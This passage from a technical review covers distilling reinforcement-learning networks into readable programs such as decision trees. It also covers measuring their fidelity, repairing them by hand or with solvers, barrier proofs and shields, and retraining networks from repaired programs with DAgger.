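Researchers measure how closely a program matches the network by comparing their returns or by counting how often their actions agree. The largest comparison of returns is *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), which compares about 40,000 imitations with the trained networks they copy. The imitations include trees, linear policies and smaller networks. They almost always matched the original on classic control tasks such as CartPole, but the average imitation did not match it on simulated robots or Atari games. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on the control tasks and the robots, which suggests extraction should use states the program itself reaches.

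Individual results vary more than these averages suggest. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves on ten tasks. *DiPRL* (2026) reports VIPER's scores next to those of the network it imitated and calls the difference the "distillation gap". The table shows some results from both papers and an older one from Bastani and colleagues. LunarLander requires landing a small spacecraft, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated running and walking robots, and DoorKey is a grid puzzle.

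| Task | Source | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | Ringer and Tokic | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander-v2 | Ringer and Tokic | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander-v2 | *DiPRL* | 283 | 164 |
| DoorKey | *DiPRL* | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | Ringer and Tokic | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| HalfCheetah | Bastani and colleagues | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The two HalfCheetah results show that the gap between a tree's score and its network's score means little without the tree's size and the network's quality. The older tree kept 96 per cent of its network's score and the newer one only 56 per cent, but the newer tree still scored higher because its network was more than twice as good. The older tree was also much larger, with 9,757 nodes and nearly five times as many leaves as the newer one. Few people could read either tree in full. Simple tasks need much smaller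 trees, and Ringer and Tokic pruned their CartPole tree to six leaves without losing performance.

Another way to shrink the gap is to put a linear formula in each region of the state space instead of a fixed action. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) reports returns close to the network's on every task except BipedalWalker, which simulates a two-legged robot. Its LunarLander policy needed about 60 formulas, so the better performance came with some loss of readability.

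Agreement on actions, usually called fidelity, can be very high. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted decision trees from networks that steer a team of drones on a grid. The trees, each with about 1,800 tests, chose the network's action in 97.9 per cent of held-out states. This result depended on features that the researchers had designed by hand, and fidelity was 78.2 per cent with raw observations.

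Even 97.9 per cent leaves room for trouble over a long run. With an error rate ε of 0.021 and an episode of H = 200 steps, a drone's tree and network disagree about four times per episode on average. Farooq and Iqbal give the bound

p(network fails) ≤ p(tree fails) + Hε,

which here allows a failure probability of up to 4.2 and so says nothing. To guarantee their target of at most 1 per cent collisions from the 0.3 per cent they calculated for the tree, agreement would have to exceed 99.996 per cent. In simulation the network did far better than the bound requires, with collisions in 0.2 per cent of episodes. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred close to another drone, which helps to explain the good result. Another task could have its disagreements in the dangerous states.

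High fidelity can also be trivial. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extracted trees and linear models from networks trained on Atari games. One of the networks chose the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so a one-line program would agree with it perfectly in those games.

### Faults that appear or disappear in translation

Extracting a program helps to debug a network only if the two share the fault. In the simplified Pong, Z3 found a counterexample for the extracted tree that did not occur with the original network. Bastani and colleagues added that they could not tell whether the network had other counterexamples.

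Running the network from the counterexample's starting state takes little compute and shows whether it fails there too. This check is worth doing before changing the network or drawing conclusions about it.

Extraction can also remove a fault. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree extracted from a network earned an average reward of 5,584, compared with the network's 4,530. Over 100 test episodes, it also kept the grid running for 22 per cent more steps. Ringer and Tokic suggest that their LunarLander tree, which also beat its network, may have done so because the simpler policy left out behaviour that the network had overfitted. Losing a fault is useful if the program replaces the network or trains its successor. If the original network stays in service, the tree can give a false impression of safety, because inspecting the tree will not reveal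 the fault that remains in the network.

The extracted program is especially likely to miss rare faults. Rare states contribute few examples to the dataset, and a small tree has few leaves to cover them. VIPER's weighting helps when the Q-function correctly estimates that a mistake in such a state would greatly reduce future reward, but it cannot add states that no run has visited.

Some faults survive extraction. Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole network was unstable, and so was the tree extracted from it. They replaced the network with a new oracle, a classical controller that calculates its actions from a model of the physics, and extracted a new three-node tree instead of repairing the first. They could then prove, for a close approximation of the physics, that the system returns to its goal state from a small region around it. Extracting again from a faulty oracle is likely to reproduce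 the fault, so fixing it requires a better oracle or an edit to the program.

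## Repairing the program by hand

The CartPole edits corrected a policy for a task that is easy to explain. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to extract programs for harder games, then edited them. Their paper is the fullest account so far of what a person can fix in an extracted policy.

### Trees that compare two variables

INTERPRETER imitates a network in much the same way as VIPER, over ten rounds of 10,000 steps each. The main difference is that a node can test either a single variable against a threshold or the difference between two variables, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's. A tree with such tests is called oblique, because its boundaries can run diagonally through the state space. On Atari games, none of the single-variable trees that Kohler and colleagues tried came close to the network's performance.

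CART can fit these trees without a new search procedure because INTERPRETER adds the differences to the data as extra columns. With p variables there are p(p − 1)/2 differences. The submarine game Seaquest has 172 variables and therefore 14,706 differences, and extraction with all of them ran out of memory. INTERPRETER first removes variables that never change, which leaves 54 variables and 1,431 differences. The differences have fixed weights of 1 and −1, so a rule such as θ + 0.1ω > 0 in CartPole still has no exact translation.

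The variables come from OCAtari, a tool that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory, so the program can refer to a ball or a shark instead of pixels.

The last step turns the tree into Python. Each test becomes an if-else statement, and INTERPRETER merges branches that lead to the same action. The program for Pong comes to this, in slightly simpler notation:

```
gap = player_y - ball_y
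if gap <= -0.59:
    if ball_x <= -0.61:   return "up"
    elif gap <= -0.81:    return "down"
    else:                 return "stay"
elif ball_x <= 0.05:
    if enemy_y <= 0.25:   return "down"   # the fault
    else:                 return "up"
elif ball_x - ball_y > -0.20 and gap > -0.43:
    return "up"
else:
    return "stay"
```

It scored 15.5 out of a possible 21.

### Three edits

One of the Pong program's six conditions uses the height of the opponent's paddle where it should use the height of the ball. The opponent follows the ball so closely that the two heights are 99.9 per cent correlated, so the mistake does no harm in the ordinary game, but it lowers performance in a variant where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced `enemy_y` with `ball_y`. The edited program played as well as before in the ordinary game and avoided the drop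 in the variant. An earlier fix, by Delfosse and others, had required training a new network with the opponent hidden.

This example supports reading programs, since no number of ordinary games would have exposed the fault. It is weaker evidence about the network, because when two variables are almost interchangeable, CART may pick either one, regardless of which one the network relies on. The network probably shared the fault, since the earlier work had found that many trained policies fail against the motionless opponent, but only a test of that network would show whether it did.

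In Seaquest the fault lay in the reward. The game's manual tells the player to rescue divers, but the reward comes from shooting enemies. The network learned to shoot, and the program copied it. Neither brought the divers it had collected back to the surface. Kohler and colleagues put one rule at the top of a 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. However, the new rule takes priority over every other rule, so whenever its condition holds, the submarine rises without firing or checking for sharks. The condition is also hard to understand. It tests a diver's horizontal position, presumably as a sign that a diver is on board, but a reader would need to know how OCAtari records divers to be sure.

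A missing rule is harder to spot than a wrong one. In Seaquest, a ranking of variables by their influence on the program gave a clue, because divers were not among the most influential. Watching the network and the program play confirmed that both concentrated on sharks. However, Delfosse and others had already described the Seaquest and Pong faults. The two edits show that a known fault can be easy to correct in a program, but they are weaker evidence that a reader would discover an unknown one.

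The third edit dealt with poor performance. In Tennis, a player changes sides of the net and moves in two dimensions, and no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net and joined them with a test of whether the player is above or below the opponent on the screen. The joined program outperformed single programs of 32 and 64 nodes.

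The joined program is itself a tree of about 65 nodes, and INTERPRETER already had its top test available, so the single 64-node tree could have had almost the same structure. CART missed this test, probably because it helps only further down the tree, and a person who knew the game supplied it.

### How readable are the programs?

The difference `player_y - ball_y` is easy to understand because it represents a distance. Kohler and colleagues make this argument for differences between variables in general, but it doesn't hold for `ball_x - ball_y`, which subtracts a vertical position from a horizontal one. CART doesn't check which comparisons make sense, and the Seaquest program contains three that mix horizontal and vertical positions, including a shark's height minus the earlier horizontal position of an enemy submarine.

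The same problem appeared in an experiment on fertilising maize. The oracle was a human expert's rule, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program chose exactly the same actions, and an agricultural expert confirmed that it relied on the right variables. But its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen, and the program is much harder to read and change than the original rule.

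Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 machine-learning practitioners, who compared four policies for Pong: the INTERPRETER program, a set of polynomial equations, a long list of if-then rules and a short list of weighted logical rules. They rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell how much each variable mattered, follow how the policy chose an action, check that it acted for the right reasons, and easily correct it. The INTERPRETER program received the highest ratings on all four questions.

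The survey measured only impressions, since participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully and had no task they could get right or wrong. It covered one game, whose program is very short. Participants were also asked for their names, which may have made them more polite.

More importantly, the INTERPRETER program on the form was the faulty one, which still tested the opponent's height. Participants rated it highest for acting for the right reasons, although the same paper corrects it for acting for a wrong one. This shows that a high trust rating is poor evidence that a program is correct. Participants might still have found the fault if someone had asked them to look for one.

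### The LEAPS editing study

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, asked people to repair programs. Their method, LEAPS, first learns a continuous space in which nearby points correspond to programs with similar behaviour, then searches that space for a program that earns a high reward. It does not extract programs from a network that plays the game. Its programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. Unlike decision trees, they can contain loops.

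Three people with programming experience, none of whom knew the language or the tasks, tried to improve three mediocre programs. In TopOff the robot must add a marker wherever there is one already, in FourCorner it must put a marker in each corner, and in Harvester it must pick up a marker from every cell. Participants had 30 minutes per program, including the time to learn the language. They could change up to five statements on the first attempt and up to three on the second. Adding, removing or altering one action, condition or loop counted as one change. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is the maximum.

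| Task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1 per cent with three edits and 125 per cent with five. FourCorner raises both averages considerably because its original score was so low. Without it, they would be about 46 and 53 per cent, still a large gain for half an hour's work.

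The FourCorner scores also give an idea of how much individuals differed. If each corner is worth a quarter of the score, the reported averages and standard deviations fit only one pattern, in which two participants solved the task completely under both limits, while the third reached three corners with five edits and gained nothing with three edits.

One successful FourCorner repair shows how participants worked. The original program consisted mostly of more than 30 right turns, nearly all of which cancelled out, and it put down a single marker. The participant left the useless turns alone and added three statements near the end: a loop that runs four times, an inner loop that runs nine times, and a step forward inside it. The robot now walked along each side of the grid and put down a marker at the end. The repair was closer to writing a short solution inside a bad program than to finding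 a fault. The fixed count of nine steps also ties it to one grid size, although the language has a loop that runs until the robot reaches a wall.

Besides reading the program, participants could watch the robot carry out the current version and see its score, so they could experiment until the score went up. No comparison group worked without the original program or wrote a new one from scratch. The three-edit attempts also came second, after participants had practised on the same program. The study shows that people can quickly improve a short program when they have a simulator and a score, but it does not show how much the program's text helped them.

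### Can people locate faults?

A direct test would be to plant a fault in an extracted program, give one group of people the program's text and another group only recordings of the policy running, and count how many in each group find the fault. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this, although several of the more recent ones come close.

Qian and colleagues gave participants game states and a policy extracted from an Atari network, and asked which action the policy would take. This tests whether people can follow a program, which is a different skill from noticing that it is wrong. Someone can trace the Pong program to the correct output without wondering why it reads the opponent's height. In a second task, participants watched clips of the original and extracted policies and rated how much they trusted each.

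*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) includes a fault-finding task in a highway driving simulation. One group of users had a tool for searching for particular kinds of behaviour, and the other had a method that selects video highlights. Both groups looked for faults in the agent's behaviour, but neither had a program to read.

Other researchers have tried to measure readability without people, because user studies are expensive. Kohler and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison of extracted policies, rewrote each policy as plain Python and measured the time it took to compute an action and the size of the code. Computing time stands in for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and size for the effort of reading the whole policy. Neither measure reflects faults in the program, since replacing `enemy_y` with `ball_y` in the Pong program leaves both almost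 unchanged.

The 2025 paper also cites user studies that found ordinary decision trees easier to understand than oblique ones. INTERPRETER's comparisons between variables are simpler than the weighted sums in a general oblique tree, but these studies suggest they may still make its programs somewhat harder to read. The better performance on Atari probably justifies this, since a more readable tree that plays badly would be a poor starting point for editing by hand.

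### What hand repair needs

In every successful edit, the program was short, and the editor knew what its variables meant and what the policy should do.

Whether a program's variables are meaningful depends partly on what the state includes. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the state for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, the agent cannot learn to act on it. An editor could not write a rule about oxygen either. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the walls of the maze as background, so a program could not refer to them. Qian and colleagues avoid hand-chosen variables by training a network to compress the screen into 16 numbers. A tree can test those numbers, but an editor who wanted a rule about ghosts would first have to find out which numbers, if any, represent ghosts.

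Short programs work well only on some tasks. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games and matched it on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but it failed on two others, Walker2d and Hopper. A larger tree might do better on these, but Ringer and Tokic note that extracted trees are already often too large for people to understand reliably. Extraction may therefore be unable to produce debuggable programs for the tasks that need them most.

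It is easy to tell what the right behaviour is in Pong, where the paddle should follow the ball, and in Seaquest, where the manual states the goal. It is much harder for a hopping robot. Most people can see that the robot has fallen, but few could say what torque its knee should have applied half a second earlier. Even an expert would need to run the edited program to judge the change. The editors in both studies ran the edited program directly in a simulator instead of training a network on it.

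## Repairing the program automatically

A solver can make some of the edits that people made by hand in Pong and Seaquest, if someone specifies exactly what the program should do. The simplest specification is a short list of states with the right action for each.

### A worked example

This CartPole tree tests the pole's angle θ, in radians, and its angular velocity ω, in radians per second. It has two adjustable thresholds, p and q.

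```
if theta >= p:      return right    # p = 0.10
elif omega >= q:    return right    # q = 0.50
else:               return left
```

The structure makes sense, because the cart should go right when the pole leans or falls to the right. But the thresholds may be wrong. Suppose an engineer watches the policy run, picks three states and names the correct action in each. Each state then gives a constraint on p and q.

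| State | Current action | Required action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: θ = 0.04, ω = 0.30 | left | right | p ≤ 0.04 or q ≤ 0.30 |
| B: θ = 0.02, ω = −0.40 | left | left | p > 0.02 and q > −0.40 |
| C: θ = 0.06, ω = −0.80 | left | left | p > 0.06 and q > −0.80 |

The tree is wrong only in state A. The constraints from states B and C preserve behaviour that is already right. The solver looks for values that satisfy all three constraints and make |p − 0.10| + |q − 0.50| as small as possible. Without state C, the smallest repair would lower p to 0.04. But state C's constraint keeps p above 0.06, so the solver can satisfy state A's only by changing q. The smallest change that works lowers q from 0.50 to 0.30 and leaves p at 0.10.

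The repaired tree acts correctly in all three states but still fails the task. From an upright start at rest, it pushes left until the pole tips to the right. With CartPole's standard constants, the pole then keeps leaning right, and the cart follows it off the track before step 200. It would help if the engineer added a fourth state, θ = 0.05, ω = 0 with the action "right", because the solver would then have to lower q to 0. At any lean below 0.10 radians, the tree would then act like the velocity tree in the discussion of the distillation gap, which kept the pole up for the 39 steps calculated there.

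### Repair from a few corrections

*Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) presents SRTR, a debugging tool for robots built on this principle. Its main example is a soccer robot whose program switches between separate controllers for reaching, intercepting, catching and kicking the ball. The controllers work, but the switching conditions contain about a dozen numbers, and values that suit the simulator often fail on a real carpet.

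After a run, the user finds a moment in the log when the robot was using the wrong controller and names the right one. SRTR inserts the sensor readings from that moment into the code and simplifies it until only the adjustable numbers remain. In one example, the robot should have kicked a ball that was 50 units away and 40 units to one side. Two of the conditions for kicking reduce to 50 < m and 40 < 0.5m, where m is a maximum distance, initially set to 80. The second condition fails because half of 80 is exactly 40. The solver raised m to 80.5, but any value above 80 would work, so there is no smallest possible repair.

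The factor 0.5 is the sine of another parameter, a viewing angle. SMT solvers have no general procedure for trigonometric functions of unknowns, so SRTR treats that angle as fixed and cannot repair it.

Corrections from people may contradict one another, and an ordinary SMT solver would then return only "unsatisfiable". SRTR uses MaxSMT, a variant that may break some constraints at a price. It minimises

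Σᵢ wᵢ + Σⱼ |δⱼ|,

where δⱼ is the change to parameter j, and wᵢ is 0 if the new values satisfy correction i and a fixed penalty H if they don't. A larger H satisfies more corrections but allows bigger changes. The formula adds up changes in distance, angle and time, so the choice of units can affect which parameter the solver moves.

Holtz and colleagues tested three robot programs in thousands of simulated situations. One was the soccer attacker, another deflects passes, and the third docks with a charging station. For comparison, an expert with full access to the code and the simulator spent 30 minutes adjusting the numbers by hand.

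| Program | Corrections given to SRTR | Success before repair | After the expert's changes | After SRTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflector | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docker | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A comparison with one expert is weak evidence about experts in general. The comparison with an exhaustive search over six of the attacker's parameters is more convincing. That search also reached 89 per cent, so SRTR had probably found close to the best result possible by adjusting those parameters. The search took 1,300 hours of processor time, and SRTR took 10 milliseconds.

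How well the repair works depends heavily on which corrections are used. When Holtz and colleagues drew corrections at random from a set of 40, a single one sometimes raised the attacker's success rate a lot and sometimes hardly changed it. The average success rate peaked at 87 per cent with 23 corrections, so the two corrections that produced the 89 per cent in the table were probably unusually informative.

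With the numbers from the simulator, the attacker scored in about 25 per cent of 90 trials on a real robot. Three corrections raised this to 73 per cent, and two more raised it to about 85 per cent. A more complicated attacker that the same group had tuned for a 2017 competition scored in about 75 per cent, though part of its program dealt with situations that the trials left out.

These corrections mark when the robot should have switched. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020) adds corrections for switches that should not have happened, which it generates by simulating forward from the mistake. It also extends the tests to autonomous driving.

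A decision tree has the same form as these switching conditions, so the method should also work on an extracted policy. But it changes only numbers, so it could not have added the rule about divers to the Seaquest program. It also relies on a person to find the moment when the policy went wrong.

### When the fault comes before the failure

That moment can be hard to find, because the last action before a failure is often correct. Suppose the pole in CartPole leans 0.15 radians to the right and is falling at 1.5 radians per second. It is still within the 12° limit, but even if the policy pushes right, which is the best it can do, the pole passes the limit three steps later. If the pole were falling at 1 radian per second, the same pushes would have kept it within the limit. The mistake was an earlier push that let the pole gain speed, so correcting the last action would not help.

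Ordinary software has the same problem. Jobstmann, Griesmayer and Bloem (2005), in *Program Repair as a Game*, use a program that may take a lock on each pass through a loop and must never release a lock that it doesn't hold. In simplified notation:

```
got_lock = 0
repeat any number of times:
    if condition:
        lock()
        got_lock = got_lock + 1
    if got_lock != 0:
        unlock()
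    got_lock = got_lock - 1      # the fault
```

If the first pass skips the lock, the last line sets `got_lock` to −1, and nothing visible happens. If the next pass also skips the lock, `got_lock` is not zero, so the program releases a lock it never took, one pass after the faulty line set the wrong value.

Jobstmann and colleagues treat the repair as a game between the program and its environment. The environment chooses the inputs, which here decide whether to take the lock and whether to repeat the loop. The program chooses the value of the suspect expression. It wins if the specification holds whatever the environment does. When the specification is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state, the algorithm solves the game backwards. It starts with the set A of all states that satisfy the condition and repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force a violation:

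W₀ = A
Wₖ₊₁ = { s in A : for every input, some value leads to a state in Wₖ }

When the set stops shrinking, the remaining states form the winning region, from which the program can stay safe forever. The state with the pole falling at 1.5 radians per second would be removed after three rounds, because it is three steps from failure. The repair replaces the suspect expression with one whose value always keeps the next state inside the winning region, so the program acts before failure becomes unavoidable. For the lock program, the algorithm set `got_lock` to 1 after taking the lock and to 0 at the end of each pass. This repair is correct, although the original mistake was a misplaced subtraction that belonged inside the branch that releases the lock.

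For invariants, the method finds a repair whenever changing the suspect expressions can fix the program. Properties such as "every waiting process eventually gets its turn" are harder because the right value may depend on what happened earlier, and the program would need new variables to remember it. Jobstmann and colleagues wanted repairs that leave the rest of the program unchanged. They proved that deciding whether such a repair exists is NP-complete in general, so they use a heuristic that may miss one.

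Solving the game doesn't have to take much longer than finding the fault. For a simple 16-bit processor with a planted error, a model checker took 230 seconds to show that the design was wrong, and the repair took 200 seconds. Making the repair readable takes extra work, because the exact condition for choosing each value can run to more than a hundred lines even in a small program. The algorithm shortens these conditions by using states where it has a choice of values, either because the state never occurs or because it allows several values.

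The main obstacle for control policies is that this game requires a finite number of states, whereas CartPole has four real-valued variables. *Cost-Aware Automatic Program Repair* (Samanta, Olivo and Emerson) removed that restriction for ordinary software. Its method can change several places in a program at once and produces assertions that prove the repaired program correct. For a control policy, the proof must also cover the physical system.

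### Searching for a program with a proof

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) combine extraction with repair in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts from a neural policy and searches for a program that imitates the network, together with a proof that the program is safe. It avoids dividing the state space into cells, which they say often takes automatic tools hours even for simple systems with four variables.

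The user supplies a sketch, in their experiments a weighted sum of the state variables. The search nudges the weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs both versions and moves the weights towards the better one. A version scores well if its actions are close to the network's, and it pays a large penalty for every unsafe state. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the search found the program

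action = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

A solver then tries to prove this program safe by finding a barrier function E, a polynomial in the state variables that satisfies three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state s
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′

Every run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so no run can reach an unsafe state. The proof covers runs of any length, unlike Bastani and colleagues' ten-step proof for their cart-pole tree. The states where E ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, a region that the program never leaves once inside. This region resembles the winning region of the game, but it is specific to one program and may be much smaller than the full set of safe states. The program may still be safe even if the solver finds no barrier.

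When a proof fails, the method picks a starting state, halves the region of starting states around it, and looks for a new program and barrier there. Once it succeeds, it looks for a permitted starting state that no barrier covers yet and repeats the process from there. Zhu and colleagues call such a state a counterexample, though it only lacks a proof and might not lead to a failure. This is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which each failed check directs the next search.

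One example is an oscillator with position x and velocity y. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, came with a barrier that left out the start x = 2.249, y = 2. A second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, covered the remaining starts. The finished policy tests which barrier region the current state is in and applies the matching formula. The method can therefore add branches that nobody wrote, which SRTR cannot do. However, the policy is harder to read, because each test is a fourth-degree polynomial with about a dozen terms. The loop may also run forever, because nothing stops the region of starts from shrinking.

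Searching for a program without a network can fail. When Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear pendulum program directly, with its action limited to between −1 and 1, neither reinforcement learning nor random search produced a safe one. With the network as an oracle, they quickly found a linear program that satisfied the limit.

### The program as a guard

The verified program can act as a shield for the network instead of replacing it, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues and later in REVEL. The program takes over whenever a model of the system predicts that the network's action would lead outside the invariant.

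The tests covered 15 systems, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. Without the shield, the networks violated the specification in eight of the systems. The shield prevented all of these failures and increased the running time by between 2.03 and 21.31 per cent. Its workload varied, as four of the eight systems show.

| System | Failures without shield | Interventions by shield | Added running time | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
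|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44 | 59 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 694 | 1,135 |

In this version of CartPole, the pole may lean up to 30° but the cart must stay within 0.3 metres of the centre. The program replaced fewer than one in 2,000 of the network's decisions. On its own, the program was safe but took nearly three times as long to bring the system to rest, which is a good reason to keep the network.

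Results were much worse for the 18-variable oscillator. Its network kept steering back towards the unsafe region, and about a quarter of the interventions were not needed to prevent an unsafe decision. Zhu and colleagues attribute these unnecessary interventions to the heavy penalty on unsafe states, which meant the program was optimised more for safety than for closeness to the network.

More flexible barriers can reduce unnecessary interventions but take longer to evaluate. In a car-steering task, raising the barrier polynomial's degree from four to eight cut interventions by only 4 per cent, while the overhead rose from about 7 per cent to 27 per cent. With degree two, the solver found no barrier for that task within two hours.

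The proof allows for bounded disturbances, such as an unknown curve in the road, but not for larger errors in the model.

### Patches from a language model

Repair methods that alternate between proposing a change and checking it can do each step in different ways. In *Repair with On-The-Fly Program Analysis*, Könighofer and Bloem compute candidate repairs and refine them using counterexamples, and the checker can be a set of tests, a model checker or a person. A language model could propose the candidates instead. *Weight-Space Programming* applied this design to a network's weights and used a model checker to check the changes, while *LangProp* used scores from test runs to check its language model's control code.

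*Execution-free program repair* (Huang, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) repairs ordinary software using a program prover instead of tests, because tests can miss a wrong patch. If a sound verifier accepts a patch, the patch satisfies the specification, regardless of how it was produced.

A language model can add a rule or reorganise a program, whereas a MaxSMT solver only fills in values that someone has marked as unknown. However, the solver can find the smallest change, and it can prove when no choice of those values will work. A language model may rewrite much more than it needs to, and its failure to find a patch does not prove that none exists.

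A proof doesn't protect behaviour that the specification leaves out. *Program Repair without Regret* (2013) criticises earlier repair methods because they may break correct behaviour that no specification or test describes. Jobstmann and colleagues likewise advise that a designer should review each automatic repair. States B and C in the CartPole example help guard against this problem, but only for the tree's behaviour in those two states.

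### When the specification is wrong

Sometimes the specification needs repair rather than the program. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) considers a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification guarantees that the pump runs after high water and stays off after methane, when running it could cause an explosion. It also assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and a shield built on the specification has no defined behaviour.

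Their method checks for broken assumptions while the policy runs. When it detects one, it pauses the policy and weakens the assumptions just enough to fit what happened. A synthesis tool then tests whether any controller can still meet the guarantees. If none can, the method weakens the guarantees too and builds a new shield. In the mine, the new rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. Both rules are short logical formulas, so a person can read exactly what changed.

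The networks trained while the assumption held and were then tested in a mine where it didn't. With the adaptive shield, the network always met the repaired specification and received an average reward of −765. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also met it, but averaged only −1,018. With the strongest fixed shield, the average reward was slightly higher than with the adaptive one, at −747, but the network never met the specification.

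The record is perfect partly because Georgescu and colleagues measure success against the weakened guarantees. Weakening the methane rule instead would also have removed the conflict, but at the risk of an explosion. Logic alone does not determine which guarantee matters more. Georgescu and colleagues' Seaquest experiment involved a similar choice. When the submarine's oxygen began to run out faster than the specification assumed, the repair kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero and dropped some obligations to reach divers. Kohler and colleagues, by contrast, had edited their Seaquest program to put divers first.

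A specification can also be too vague to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which makes specifications stricter. It works on tasks in which an agent must reach a series of regions while avoiding others. When a policy keeps failing at one stage, AutoSpec examines its successful and failed runs and tries four changes in turn: shrinking the target or safe region, adding a waypoint, restricting the starting states, and finding another route. In one maze, the target region included a room from which the agent could not escape. Excluding that room from the target raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent.

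Every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the changes cannot weaken the original requirements. This also means that AutoSpec cannot correct a specification that requires the wrong thing, or detect a requirement that the user forgot unless breaking it makes the stated task harder.

In randomly generated mazes of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20 to 60 per cent, while the average computing time grew from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec needs some successful runs from the learning algorithm. When one learning algorithm spread its exploration across all stages of a 100-room task at once, several stages never succeeded, so AutoSpec had no data to refine them with.

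## Training a network to imitate the repaired program

In the third step of MORL's cycle, a network learns to imitate the repaired program P′. It learns only from examples of what P′ does, so it cannot learn a correction that the examples don't show.

### How small errors compound

With P′ as the oracle, the behaviour-cloning loss is the average of

−ln π(P′(s) | s, w)

over the states s that P′ visited. A network that gives the program's action a probability of 0.99 in every state has a loss of about 0.01, which looks excellent. But if it draws its actions from these probabilities, it takes a wrong one in 1 per cent of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

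A single wrong push seldom ends a CartPole episode, but it may move the system towards states that P′ never visited, where further mistakes are more likely. If the network always chooses its most probable action, it avoids random errors, but in any state where that action is wrong, it repeats the mistake each time it returns.

Ross and colleagues give a bound on the damage. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode lasts T steps, and the network errs with probability ε in the states that the oracle visits. Then

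J(network) ≤ J(oracle) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. One factor of T counts the steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps that can go badly afterwards. With ε = 0.01 and T = 200, the bound allows an extra cost of 400 in an episode that can cost at most 200, so it guarantees nothing.

Some problems are this bad, such as a sequence-prediction task cited by Ross and colleagues, in which the learner trains with the correct previous output as its input but later has to use its own. For an error rate of 1 per cent, their formula gives about 76 mistakes in 200 steps, compared with two if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. MORL used plain behaviour cloning, and one of its clones scored more than a third lower than the program it imitated.

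### DAgger with a program as oracle

With DAgger, the T²ε in the bound becomes uTε plus a constant. The error rate ε is now measured in the states the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. If the oracle can recover from any mistake, so that u is only 5, the main term in the example falls from 400 to 10. If it can't recover, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. A repaired program is therefore a better teacher if it can bring a badly leaning pole back upright as well as keep an upright one balanced. Because a neural network's loss is not convex, the bound is only a guide here, as it is for decision trees.

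Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger with a computer algorithm as the oracle. The task was to play Super Mario Bros. from simple features of the screen, and the oracle was a planner that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate what would happen next. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its runs contained no examples of Mario standing directly against one. The cloned player often got stuck there, and training on more of the planner's runs did not help. With DAgger, the learner got stuck in early rounds, was given the planner's actions for those states and learned to escape. It eventually covered an average of 2,980 units of stages about 4,250 units long. Letting the planner make some of the moves in the early rounds raised this slightly, to 3,030.

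The 20 rounds of training used 100,000 labelled states, which a short program could supply in moments.

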